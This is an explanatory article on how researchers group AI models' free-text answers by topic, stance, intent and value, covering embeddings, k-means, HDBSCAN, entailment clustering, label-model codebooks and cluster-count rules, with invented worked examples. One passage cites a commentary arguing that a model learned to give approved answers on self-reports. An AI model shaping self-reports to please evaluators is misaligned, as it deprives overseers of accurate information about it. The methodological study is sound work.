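# Grouping AI models' free-text answers by intent and value: methods, risks and checks

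## What does it mean to group model answers by intent or value?

Grouping free-text answers is a way to summarise a large body of text. A researcher asks one or more AI language models open questions, sorts the answers into groups that seem to have something in common, and gives each group a name, such as "protective values" or "requests for memory". The published finding consists of these names and the share of answers under each. Survey researchers have long done this with people's written answers, which they call coding. It is now done at a larger scale, often with another language model reading the answers. The *studied model* writes the answers, and the *label model* reads them and assigns, names or merges the groups. The label model may be the studied model itself or another model from the same family. A *cluster* is any group that a procedure puts together, and it becomes a *category*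 when a person or model gives it a name and a meaning.

### Why ask open questions?

Multiple-choice answers are far easier to score than free text. Answers such as "agree" or "option 3" need no interpretation, and results from different models can be compared directly. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that use language models to simulate human opinion. Only 11 included any open text, and 4 relied mainly on it.

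Closed questions limit answers to categories the researcher thought of beforehand, so they miss unlisted views, force mixed views into the nearest category and leave out the reasons. Ma and colleagues raise this objection for models that stand in for human respondents, but it also applies to studies of the values that models themselves express, where some experiments support it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave models the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice questionnaire about politics, and varied how strictly the prompt required them to pick an option. Their answers changed when the prompt did not force a choice, when the forcing instruction was reworded, and when they could write freely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two extra options, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of those two between 48.2% and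 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded a definite preference in all of those cases.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, choices between conflicting values, and spontaneous answers across 5,144 situations. The value profile from the ratings carried over better to the conflict choices than to the spontaneous answers, so a questionnaire score is an unreliable guide to what the same model will write without being given options.

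Evidence is mixed on whether free text shows a model's values more accurately than multiple choice. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used eight thousand questions on more than 300 topics, partly to compare multiple-choice with open-ended versions, and found models relatively consistent across paraphrases. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the work on answer formats and finds disagreement even about the direction of the effect. In one study, models' choices drifted towards random once the researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options, while in another the models' cultural leanings grew stronger without fixed options. Free text does leave room for answers that nobody listed, including "nothing" and "it depends", and it keeps the reasons, which are most of what one wants to know in a study of values.

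The drawback of free text is that it can't be averaged. As *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) puts it, the analyst must first "map the raw response into an analyzable object". The problem grows with the number of answers. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, which produced just over 148,000 texts, according to Dagens PS's *Forskare*. Even someone who read them all would need categories to report on them.

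### Topic, stance, intent and value

*Topic* is what an answer mentions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) invited several of Anthropic's Claude models to talk about anything they liked and counted the subjects that came up. For Claude Opus 4, bioluminescence ranked sixth under one of the prompts. The count shows that the subject came up often, but not what point it served in the texts.

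*Stance* is whether an answer is for or against something. The Chalmers team sorted by stance: each text counted as neutral, positive or negative towards the issue as worded, and the team then compared the results with the positions of the Swedish parties. Stance and topic come apart easily. Hobbs and Green (2025), in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes*, study people's answers to open political questions, and give the case of three respondents who all strongly disapprove of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. One writes about "free enterprise", another about the "individual mandate", another about "socialism". That makes three topics and one stance. Hobbs and Green argue that people start from a general attitude and then pick a narrow statement to stand in for it, so that a perfectly accurate record of the statement can still miss the attitude. They tested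 this on people who answered the same questions more than once. Scores built to capture the broader attitude were more stable over time than hand-coded narrow categories. (Whether anything in a language model corresponds to the general attitude is a separate matter.)

*Intent* is what the speaker is trying to achieve. The term is common in analyses of user requests. For example, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) sorts what people type into Microsoft's M365 Copilot by "user intent". The intent of a model's answer is the aim the text presents, such as getting a better result for the user or declining to ask for anything.

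*Value* is the consideration that justifies the answer. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) defines it as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response, and judges it from the visible text. Intent and value often match, since someone who wants to help usually appeals to helpfulness, but answers with different intents can appeal to the same value. Value requires the most interpretation from the reader, because many answers never state their justification.

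"Intent" here describes the text. A reader can work out what a character in a novel is trying to get without supposing that the character exists, and a label model can do the same with a chatbot's answer. Sorting answers this way doesn't establish whether the studied model has intentions, or whether the reason it gives played any part in producing the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million pairwise decisions from five models in five deployment contexts, and the models' preferences shifted far more with the context than with paraphrasing, option order or sampling temperature. A finding that a model "values" something may therefore hold only for the setting in which it was tested. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* uses the word "preference" for simplicity, but allows that the answers may come from algorithms unrelated to preferences as people understand them.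 *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on what Anthropic published about one of its models, goes further and argues that the model "learned to give approved answers on self-reports".

### Eight invented answers

The following example is made up. Suppose a researcher asks, "What would you change about how you are used?" and gets eight answers.

| | Answer | Topic | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
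| A | Remember past chats, to help people better | memory | serve users better |
| B | Remember past chats, because forgetting is a loss | memory | improve its own situation |
| C | Nothing, I am content | no change | express contentment |
| D | Let me leave abusive chats | bad uses | improve its own situation |
| E | Do not use me to deceive | bad uses | prevent harm to others |
| F | More time to check my work | errors | serve users better |
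| G | Nothing, I have no wants | no change | deny having wants |
| H | Tell people clearly when I err | errors | serve users better |

Grouping by topic gives four pairs: AB, CG, DE and FH. Grouping by intent gives five groups: AFH, BD, C, E and G. Only F and H are together in both groupings.

The headline "a quarter of answers ask for memory" is correct under the topic grouping, since A and B are two of the eight answers. The intent grouping has no memory category. It puts A with the answers about serving users and B with the request to leave abusive chats. The researcher would instead write that three in eight answers aim to serve users better, or that a quarter ask for something for the model's own sake. All three statements are true of the same eight texts, but they would give a newspaper reader quite different impressions of the model.

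Grouping by stance is coarser, with six answers in favour of some change and two (C and G) against. Grouping by value cuts across all the earlier groupings, because E and H both appeal to honesty although neither topic nor intent puts them together. F is hard to classify by value, because wanting more time to check one's work might rest on accuracy or on helpfulness. The answer doesn't make clear which, so two careful readers could disagree without either being wrong.

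Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies the model) describes automated interviews in which another Claude model asked about 17 aspects of Mythos Preview's circumstances, with around 50 interviews on each. Asked about its lack of long-term memory, Mythos Preview mostly suggested a memory feature, saying it wanted this for the sake of relationships with users and denying other motives. Asked about the potential for harmful mistakes, it suggested a feedback mechanism, for the users' benefit and not its own. A tally of requested features would count memory and feedback separately and omit the reasons the model gave. The card lists the request for a tool to end conversations under two headings, one on autonomy and one on dignity and safety, so a single request can belong to more than one group. Anthropic was still using such interviews for Mythos 5.1 in September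 2026.

Press reports depend on the same choices. In October 2026 the analytics firm ModelCompare asked a set of models, three times each, for their most controversial take about humans. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* reported that 29 of 35 answers expressed one idea, that humans care more about belonging to a group than about discovering the truth. NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'*, which counts 14 models, describes the shared view more loosely, as humans being less rational than they believe and following the group. It quotes one answer each from eleven models. Some fit the narrow version exactly, such as Grok 4.7's "Humans would rather be wrong together than right alone." But GPT-6.1 Terra's answer is about wanting to feel like a good person more than wanting to do good, and GLM 5.3's is about preferring good intentions to good outcomes.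 A theme as wide as "humans deceive themselves" would include nearly all of the eleven, while "belonging beats truth" would include perhaps half. Eleven quotations can't overturn a count of 35 answers, but they show that the figure of 29 is hard to interpret without knowing how wide the theme was.

### Where categories come from, and what goes into them

A researcher can fix the categories in advance, usually with a *codebook*, a set of written definitions and rules for deciding which answers belong where. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses one to code people's free-text answers. Its code "honest" means being truthful in words and actions, and a separate block of codes covers usability. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) lets a model answer a survey question freely, then uses a label model to identify which preset answer option the text expresses. *Do Language Models Think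 Consistently?* (2025) uses a label model to replace each value found in an answer with the closest of 301 listed values.

Fixed categories make studies comparable, but they can also bring back the weakness of multiple-choice questions. The instruction for the 301 values is to choose the closest match, with no option to reply that none fits, so a value that nobody foresaw gets the label of the most similar value on the list.

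Data-driven categories come from the answers themselves. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), an algorithm groups similar explanations written by human raters, and a language model summarises each group as a theme. This can reveal categories that nobody expected, though another batch of answers may produce different ones. Many projects mix the approaches. *AI in the Enterprise* merged a list from Microsoft's product managers with intents that a language model had found in public ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic organised its interview results under headings that follow the questions, and separately reported themes that ran across the answers: consent, autonomy and relationships with users.

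Assignment can be *single-label*, with one category per answer, or *multi-label*, with as many as apply. For *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic interviewed people about their hopes for AI and had Claude categorise what each person wanted most. "Professional excellence" was the most common category, at 18.8%. A person with two strong hopes was counted under only one of them. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) allows several categories because one response often contains more than one theme. A student who asks about work culture and job interviews, for example, is placed in two clusters. Answer A in the invented example could also be labelled both "memory" and "helpfulness". With multi-label assignment, the shares need not add up to 100%, so readers need to know what each percentage is a share of. In the chats that Huang and colleagues analysed, "helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of conversations but makes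 up only about 6% of all the values recorded, because each conversation has about four values on average.

That last difference is partly one of *unit of analysis*, the thing being counted. The unit may be the whole answer, a single sentence, or a label produced by *extraction*, which turns an answer into one or more short labels such as "honesty" before any grouping. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) groups sentences from models' written reasoning by the job each one does in the argument, whatever its subject. Counting sentences gives longer passages more weight. This could matter a lot for the Mythos Preview interviews, where the model's final statements were often very long and consisted mostly of doubts about its own moral status. Grouping those statements sentence by sentence would probably make "uncertainty about itself" the largest category by far.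 Anthropic summarised whole interviews and left the hedging out of its table, so the table has no such category.

### Four places where the sorting can go wrong

The first step is to represent each answer in a form that a procedure can group, either as extracted labels or as an *embedding*, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get similar lists. A and B open with the same three words. If the representation captures wording better than purpose, the procedure will group them together, and no later step can recover the difference between helping people and regretting a loss.

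The *cluster count*, written K, is the number of groups the procedure returns or is told to return. *Labels have Human Values* tried every K from 2 to 6 and, for one of its data sets, chose 3 because an expert judged that it kept the groups most distinct. A different K would have produced a different list of values.

A group's name can mislead even when the grouping is reasonable. Calling the pair CG "satisfied with current use" describes C correctly but reads satisfaction into G, which is a claim to have no wants at all. BD could be named "wellbeing" or "self-interest", and the second name would make the same two sentences sound more alarming.

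Problems can also arise after publication, when other people treat the labels as measurements. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) points out that researchers often assume that variables derived from text have no systematic error once they are built. Later studies reuse labels on that assumption. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranks models' values using a data set of 43,960 questions. The 3,302 values in that data set derive from the ones that Huang and colleagues had a Claude model extract from conversations with Claude. The rankings sometimes predicted what models did in new situations, but not consistently. An error in the original extraction would be hard to detect from the rankings.

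## How are free-text answers turned into clusters?

Researchers mostly group free-text answers in one of three ways. They convert each answer into numbers and group answers whose numbers are close together, group two answers when each implies the other, or have a label model write a codebook and sort the answers by it. Many systems combine these methods. Each method groups the eight invented answers to "What would you change about how you are used?" differently.

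### Turning answers into numbers

The first method starts from an embedding of each answer, a list that often holds several hundred numbers. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) gives the example that the lists for "I like apples" and "I like oranges" resemble each other more than either resembles the list for "Trains are fast". A single number in the list usually has no meaning a person could name.

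The usual measure of how alike two lists x and y are is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction affects the result. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposites. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Many systems first scale every list to length one. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for spotting unreliable answers to questions about images, does this. After scaling, cosine similarity is the top line alone, and the squared straight-line distance between two texts equals 2 − 2cos(x,y), so both measures rank pairs of texts in the same order.

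A high similarity doesn't mean that two texts make the same claim. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) grouped 70 million claims from 27 language models in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, and they warn against relying on similarity alone. Their example is the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory". Adding "not" gives a sentence with a similarity of 0.94 to the original, while changing "information" to "quantum" gives 0.805, so the contradiction is rated closer to the original than the claim about another field.

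Before grouping, researchers often shorten each text's list of numbers to a handful, a step called *dimension reduction*. With hundreds of numbers per text, most pairs of texts end up at similar distances, and crowded regions become hard to find. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the texts differ most. UMAP, another common method, is designed to keep each text's nearest neighbours nearby, but it distorts longer distances and depends partly on random choices. Either method can discard the difference the researcher cares about. For example, if the answers vary a lot in wording and only a little in purpose, principal component analysis will mostly keep the differences in wording.

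Suppose embedding and reduction turn each of the eight answers into two coordinates. These coordinates are invented and assume that answers with shared wording end up close together, as they often do.

| | Answer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Remember past chats, to help people better | (1, 6) |
| B | Remember past chats, because forgetting is a loss | (1, 7) |
| C | Nothing, I am content | (9, 7) |
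| D | Let me leave abusive chats | (3, 5) |
| E | Do not use me to deceive | (5, 2) |
| F | More time to check my work | (7, 2) |
| G | Nothing, I have no wants | (9, 8) |
| H | Tell people clearly when I err | (6, 3) |

### k-means

*K-means* is the simplest way to group such points. The user chooses the cluster count K, and the algorithm looks for the K groups that make this total as small as possible:

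$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i\in C_k}\|x_i-\mu_k\|^2$$

Here C_k is the set of answers in cluster k, and μ_k is the cluster's centre, the average position of those answers. J is the sum of the squared distances from each answer to the centre of its cluster. Checking every possible grouping would take far too long for a large collection, so the algorithm starts from K provisional centres. It repeatedly assigns each answer to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the answers assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when nothing changes.

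With K = 3 and starting centres at B, C and D, the first round puts A with B, G with C, and E, F and H with D. The centre of A and B is then (1, 6.5), and the centre of D, E, F and H is (5.25, 3). D is now closer to the centre of A and B (squared distance 6.25) than to the centre of its own cluster (9.06), so it switches. No answer moves after that, and the final clusters are ABD, CG and EFH. J has fallen from 15.75 to 7.83.

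If the algorithm starts from A, B and D instead, the same two steps group A with B, leave D on its own, and put C, E, F, G and H in a mixed group. J is then 46.5, about six times as high as before, but neither step can lower it. Researchers usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. This deals with most bad starts, but the researcher still has to choose K, and there are several competing rules for choosing it.

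Even the better grouping doesn't sort the answers by intent. A, B and D all mention chats, but the aim in A is to serve users better, while in B and D it is to get something for the model itself. K-means also assigns every answer to a group, so an answer unlike all the others still goes into the nearest one.

Extracting labels before clustering can reduce the influence of wording. *Semantic Operators* (2024), which describes a general system for processing text with language models, uses a model to predict a label for each text, then embeds the labels and clusters them with k-means. If the label for A were "serving users" and the label for F were "quality of service", the two would probably have similar embeddings. The labels largely determine the clusters, so the prompt used to generate them matters as much as K does.

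### HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering

*HDBSCAN* groups answers in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters, K, to be set in advance. It first measures how far each answer is from its nearest few neighbours, and treats answers in sparse regions as further from others than they are. It then links answers, starting with the closest pairs, to build a tree in which tight groups merge into looser ones. It ignores branches with fewer members than a *minimum cluster size*, keeps the remaining branches that persist over the widest range of distances, and marks every answer outside them as *noise*. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, uses one fixed radius everywhere and joins answers that have enough neighbours within it.

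With a minimum cluster size of 2, HDBSCAN finds ABD, CG and EFH, the same groups as the better k-means run. With a minimum of 3, C and G are too few to form a cluster, so HDBSCAN labels them as noise. A researcher who reported only the clusters would leave out both answers that contain no request.

Leaving out noise is sometimes the right choice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTaxo*, used HDBSCAN to find recurring claims on social media, so they dropped posts classed as noise. They set the minimum cluster size to 3 for 232,368 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and to 2 for two smaller sets of Facebook posts, hoping to keep most posts from becoming outliers. After keeping one post per cluster and removing duplicates, they had 8,103 distinct claims from the tweets and 14,408 from the 89,412 Facebook posts about climate change. The lower minimum probably explains part of why the smaller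 set gave more claims, although the subjects and platforms also differed. In a study of values, however, an answer that appears only once may be the one most worth reading.

*Agglomerative clustering* starts with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches a cut-off distance or a chosen K. The user also chooses how to measure the distance between two clusters, commonly as the average distance between their members. On the invented positions, A merges with B and C with G at a distance of 1. E, F and H are together by 1.71, and D joins A and B at 2.53. The next merge, between ABD and EFH, doesn't happen until 5.73.

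| Cut-off | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 2 | AB, CG, D, EFH |
| 3 | ABD, CG, EFH |
| 6 | ABDEFH, CG |

At a cut-off of 6, the clusters happen to match the grouping by stance. All three rows come from the same series of merges, so if researchers publish the whole series, readers can see which clusters another cut-off would have given. *HEDGE* uses a closely related method. It links two answers when their similarity passes a threshold or when one is among the other's nearest neighbours, and treats every connected set as a cluster.

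### Grouping by mutual entailment

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If each entails the other, they say the same thing in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this to measure how unsure a language model is about a factual question. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the *semantic entropy*, which is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning:

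$$SE=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two share a cluster.

The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, and the first answer starts a cluster. A small language model trained to detect entailment then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. Both answers are presented with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a complete claim. If the model finds that each answer entails the other, the new answer joins that cluster. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. Neither the number of clusters nor a cluster radius has to be set. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024),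 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept this procedure but used GPT-3.5 for the comparison, requiring it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets and found that the entailment judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. Most of these answers were short and well formed. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature until many answers became nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

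Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster saves a lot of work. It relies on sameness of meaning being *transitive*: if P means the same as Q, and Q the same as R, then P means the same as R. This holds for meaning itself, but a model that judges entailment makes errors and lets near misses through. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might therefore depend on the order of comparison, and report that they saw no noticeable problem in practice. With less clear-cut answers the problem is easy to produce. Take three more invented answers:

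- P: Remember past chats
- Q: Remember past chats and what people tell me
- R: Remember what people tell me

Suppose a lenient judge accepts P and Q as equivalent, and also Q and R, but not P and R.

| Order of processing | Clusters |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | PQ and R |
| R, Q, P | QR and P |
| Q, P, R | PQR |

In the first row, R is compared only with P, which it doesn't match, so it starts a new cluster. In the last row, Q is the first member and both other answers match it, so all three share a cluster. The texts and judgements are the same in every row, so only the order determines whether the largest cluster holds two answers or three.

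*HEDGE* avoids this by merging every chain of matches, so P, Q and R form one cluster regardless of order. But a long enough chain can join answers that have little in common. Wright and colleagues compare each new claim with the most similar earlier claims and add it to the cluster of the best match that passes in both directions. Order still matters, because if P and R come first, they open separate clusters and Q can join only one of them. They also use DBSCAN to break up any cluster with more than 100 members.

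Mutual entailment is a strict test that can separate compatible answers, even factual ones. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where their method separated answers giving "1 October 1998" from answers giving only "1998", and so wrongly rated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals that fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs".

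How the eight answers cluster depends on how strictly entailment is judged. On a strict reading, A doesn't entail B, because someone could want memory in order to help people without thinking that forgetting is a loss. G doesn't entail C, because someone could have no wants without being content. No two answers entail each other, so each forms its own cluster.

Splitting the answers into separate claims first would help. Wright and colleagues do this with a language model, three sentences at a time. Farquhar and colleagues do it for whole biographies, because long passages often agree only in part. A and B would then share the claim "I would like to remember past chats", and C and G would share "I would change nothing". But these shared claims are only topics, and each reason that distinguishes A from B would still be alone in its cluster. The method seems best suited to questions whose answers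 can be fully equivalent, which people's reasons seldom are.

### How the two kinds of cluster compare with human judgement

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had one model answer 131 questions 100 times each. Each question, such as a request to name a continent, had several correct short answers. A person grouped the responses by meaning, and the researchers measured how often each method agreed with that person about whether two responses belonged together. The figures below are for questions where the person found more than one meaning.

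| Method | Agreement over pairs |
|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 |
| Mutual entailment, judged by a small trained model | 0.85 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.05 or 0.075 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings with DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings with HDBSCAN | 0.69 |

Embeddings did nearly as well as entailment when the radius was right. But a researcher couldn't know that a radius of 0.05 works and 0.15 doesn't without a human grouping to compare against. The answers were also only a few words long, which makes this a much easier test than sorting statements of value.

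Wright and colleagues found that entailment produced more cohesive clusters than DBSCAN on embeddings but missed more members. A label model scored cohesion, meaning how far a cluster's members shared a piece of information, on a scale from 1 to 5. Entailment clusters scored 4.17 and DBSCAN clusters 3.48. Of the unclustered claims that the label model checked, entailment had wrongly left out 13.8%, against 0.4% for DBSCAN. The gap in cohesion is somewhat uncertain because the researchers had not tuned the DBSCAN settings and two human readers agreed only moderately on cohesion, with a correlation of 0.44.

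Clustering by entailment can also take a lot of computation. Checking every pair among a thousand answers in both directions requires 999,000 judgements. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces these judgements with clusters based on distance between embeddings. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) builds a network of pairwise similarities and applies spectral clustering, which uses the network's overall pattern of connections to divide it into groups. The user has to choose the number of clusters, K, in advance, which clustering by entailment does not require.

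Another option is not to form clusters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a method that keeps a graded strength for every link, so two answers can be related without being equivalent. A and B would fairly get a middling score. This works well for measuring how spread out the answers are, but a researcher who wants to report named values with percentages still has to divide the answers into groups.

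### A codebook written by a label model

A researcher can use a label model instead of measuring distances or testing for entailment. The model reads a sample of the answers and proposes categories with short definitions. The researcher, or the model in a second pass, merges duplicates and removes categories that rarely occur. The model then receives the finished codebook with each answer in turn and assigns the answer to a category.

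*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early system of this type. Older topic models described a topic as a collection of words, and researchers had to guess what connected them. TopicGPT prompts a language model for topics, and the user can add constraints or change the topics without retraining. In a test on Wikipedia articles that people had already sorted by topic, it scored 0.74 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well its groups matched the human ones. The best competing method scored 0.64.

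The choice of sample strongly affects the labels. If the label model is given A, C, D and F, it might propose "better service to users", "contentment" and "protection from abuse", with F's request for more time merged into the first. None of these fits B. If the sorting prompt has no "other" option, the model has to choose one anyway, so B's remark about loss probably ends up under "better service to users" and G's denial of having any wants under "contentment". A sample of B, E, G and H might instead lead to "continuity of memory", "honesty" and "no wants", with E and H together under "honesty". The first list sorts mainly by intent, while the second mixes topic, value and intent. A labelling prompt that asks specifically for intents would make such mixing less likely.

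Zhang and colleagues had a related problem when they sorted their social media claims. In early trials, language models gave inconsistent topics to similar claims, and the number of categories became unmanageable. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 draft topics for a sample of claims (100 from each data set in the main run), corrected the drafts by hand, and included a selection of them in every later prompt. The label model then took one claim at a time and gave it a broad, a medium and a detailed topic. For example, a tweet claiming that the vaccine had made a heart condition ten times as common went under "Vaccine Safety and Effectiveness", then "Vaccine Side Effects", then "Myocarditis Side Effect". The model could still create new topics, using the hand-corrected examples as a guide.

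A label model can also group the answers directly, without writing definitions. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, used GPT-5-mini to group models' free-text answers to medical questions by meaning, and people reviewed the results. With a written codebook, by contrast, someone else can apply the same definitions to the same answers and check whether they get the same result.

### Themes from a sparse autoencoder

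Wang and colleagues combine embeddings with a label model so that one answer can belong to several categories. They asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in their own words, and embedded the descriptions. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the embeddings. This small neural network turns each embedding x into a list z in which most numbers are zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z alone. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few entries of z non-zero. Because each text has only a few non-zero entries, an entry is most useful if it represents something that recurs across many texts.

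The researchers used 32 entries for each of the three subjects. For each entry, a label model read the highest-scoring descriptions and wrote down what they had in common. One entry scored highly for descriptions of home-cooked family meals and of rice and dumplings, and became the theme that cultural food is important to identity. The label model then read every description and marked each theme as present or absent. It found five themes in one person's description of being Mexican-American, growing up among Spanish speakers and eating a mixture of foods.

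The number of entries plays much the same role as K. Doubling it to 64 revealed some further patterns but also many duplicates. Wang and colleagues also removed a few themes, either because the label model couldn't summarise them accurately or because they concerned writing style, such as very short answers. That left 26 themes for race, 27 for gender and 28 for sexual orientation. To check the marking, people applied 24 of the themes to 100 descriptions each. Their median agreement with the label model, corrected for chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this substantial, but people and the model still disagreed on many individual markings.

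Eight answers are far too few to train such a network. With thousands of similar answers, the themes might include "mentions memory" (A and B), "objects to a bad use" (D and E), "appeals to honesty" (E and H) and "asks for nothing" (C and G). E would have two themes and F none. Researchers would not have to choose between sorting by topic and sorting by value, but the published list would mix the two.

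### Naming the clusters

K-means, HDBSCAN, agglomerative clustering and entailment all return groups without names. A person or a label model usually writes a title for each group after reading a few of its members. *Semantic Operators* shows the model the members closest to the cluster's centre, assuming these are the most typical.

In the group ABD, A is closest to the centre, B is next and D is furthest away. A label model given A and B would probably produce "remembering past chats", which leaves out the wish in D to leave abusive chats and the difference in motive between A and B. Given only A, the model might produce "helping people better", which makes the whole group sound more generous than it is. A random selection of members would sometimes include D and show that the group is mixed.

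A short title also has no room for exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for drafting topics allowed at most eight words for each one. A reader who sees "remembering past chats: 3 of 8 answers" will reasonably assume that three answers ask for memory, when only two do and the third asks for something else.

In some systems, the name of a group also determines which answers end up in it. Wang and colleagues have the label model mark every text according to the wording of the theme, and *Semantic Operators* sorts the texts again once the groups have labels. If the name were "remembering past chats", D would drop out and the count would be correct, but D would stay under "changes to how chats work". A badly chosen name does more damage in these systems because it changes the counts as well as the heading. It is also easier to catch, since a person can read an answer and decide whether the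 name applies.

### What each method leaves to the user and to chance

The table leaves out the choice of embedding model, which affects every method that uses embeddings, and any randomness from dimension reduction.

| Method | What the user sets | What can vary between runs | Can an answer have several categories? | Can it have none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | K | Starting centres | No | No |
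| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | Very little | No | Yes, as noise |
| Agglomerative clustering | Cut-off or K, and how to measure distance between clusters | Only the order of tied merges | No | No, but it can remain alone |
| Mutual entailment | The model that judges entailment, and how strictly | Order of the answers, and the judgements if a label model makes them | Only if the user splits answers into claims | No, but it can remain alone |
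| Codebook from a label model | Prompts, sample, rules for merging | Sample drawn, wording of the categories, assignments | If the prompt allows it | If the prompt allows it |
| Sparse-autoencoder themes | Number of entries, and how many may be non-zero | Starting state of the network, names of the themes, markings | Yes | Yes |

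## Why is there no single correct number of clusters?

Suppose a researcher has reduced six answers to one number each: 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. The numbers can be grouped as three tight pairs, or as four numbers near zero and a pair far away. Some standard calculations rate the first grouping higher, and others the second.

| Clusters | Best grouping | Within-cluster sum of squares, J | Mean silhouette | Variance ratio |
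|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six together | 449.5 | not defined | not defined |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 and 20, 21 | 17.5 | 0.87 | 99 |
| 3 | 0, 1 and 4, 5 and 20, 21 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 448 |
| 4 | any one pair split | 1.0 | 0.55 at most | 299 |

J, the total that k-means is designed to minimise, keeps falling as clusters are added and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster, so a researcher can't choose K by minimising it. The mean silhouette, explained below, is highest for two clusters, but the variance ratio is highest for three. The variance ratio is the spread between clusters divided by the spread inside them, adjusted for the number of clusters and points. Linking points closer than 2 gives three clusters, while linking points closer than 3.5 gives two.

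None of these results is a mistake, because each method uses a different criterion. The silhouette is lower when neighbouring clusters are close together, which lowers the score for separating 0 and 1 from 4 and 5. The variance ratio gives more weight to how tight the pairs are. Whoever sets the linking distance decides how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

### The usual selection rules

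The *elbow* rule plots J against K and picks the K where the curve bends. It assumes that splitting a real cluster reduces J much less than separating two real clusters does. For the six points, J falls by 432, then 16, then 0.5, so the bend is at K = 2. On a logarithmic scale, which shows ratios, J falls 26-fold, then 12-fold, then 1.5-fold, and the bend moves to K = 3.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that the elbow rule should be abandoned. The plot's two axes measure different things, so the angle of the bend has no meaning, and a similar bend appears even when the data have no clusters. He tested eight automatic versions of the rule on artificial data with 25 generated groups, some of which touched or overlapped. Their results ranged from 3 to 38 clusters, and several changed when he allowed a larger maximum number of clusters.

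The *silhouette* compares each point's own cluster with the nearest other one:

$$s(i)=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

Here a_i is the average distance from point i to the other members of its cluster, and b_i is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value of s near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. For the point at 1, with two clusters, a is 2.67 and b is 19.5, so s is 0.86. With three clusters, a falls to 1 but b falls to 3.5, so s drops to 0.71. The rule picks the K with the highest average s, which favours compact clusters that are far apart. It can never return a single cluster, because b is undefined without a second one. In Schubert's tests, the rule found four clusters in evenly scattered points and three in a single bell-shaped cloud.

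The *gap statistic*, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed in 2001, does allow for the answer "one". The researcher generates random data sets with points spread evenly over the same range as the real data, clusters them in the same way, and compares the results:

$$\text{Gap}(K)=E[\log J^{*}_K]-\log J_K$$

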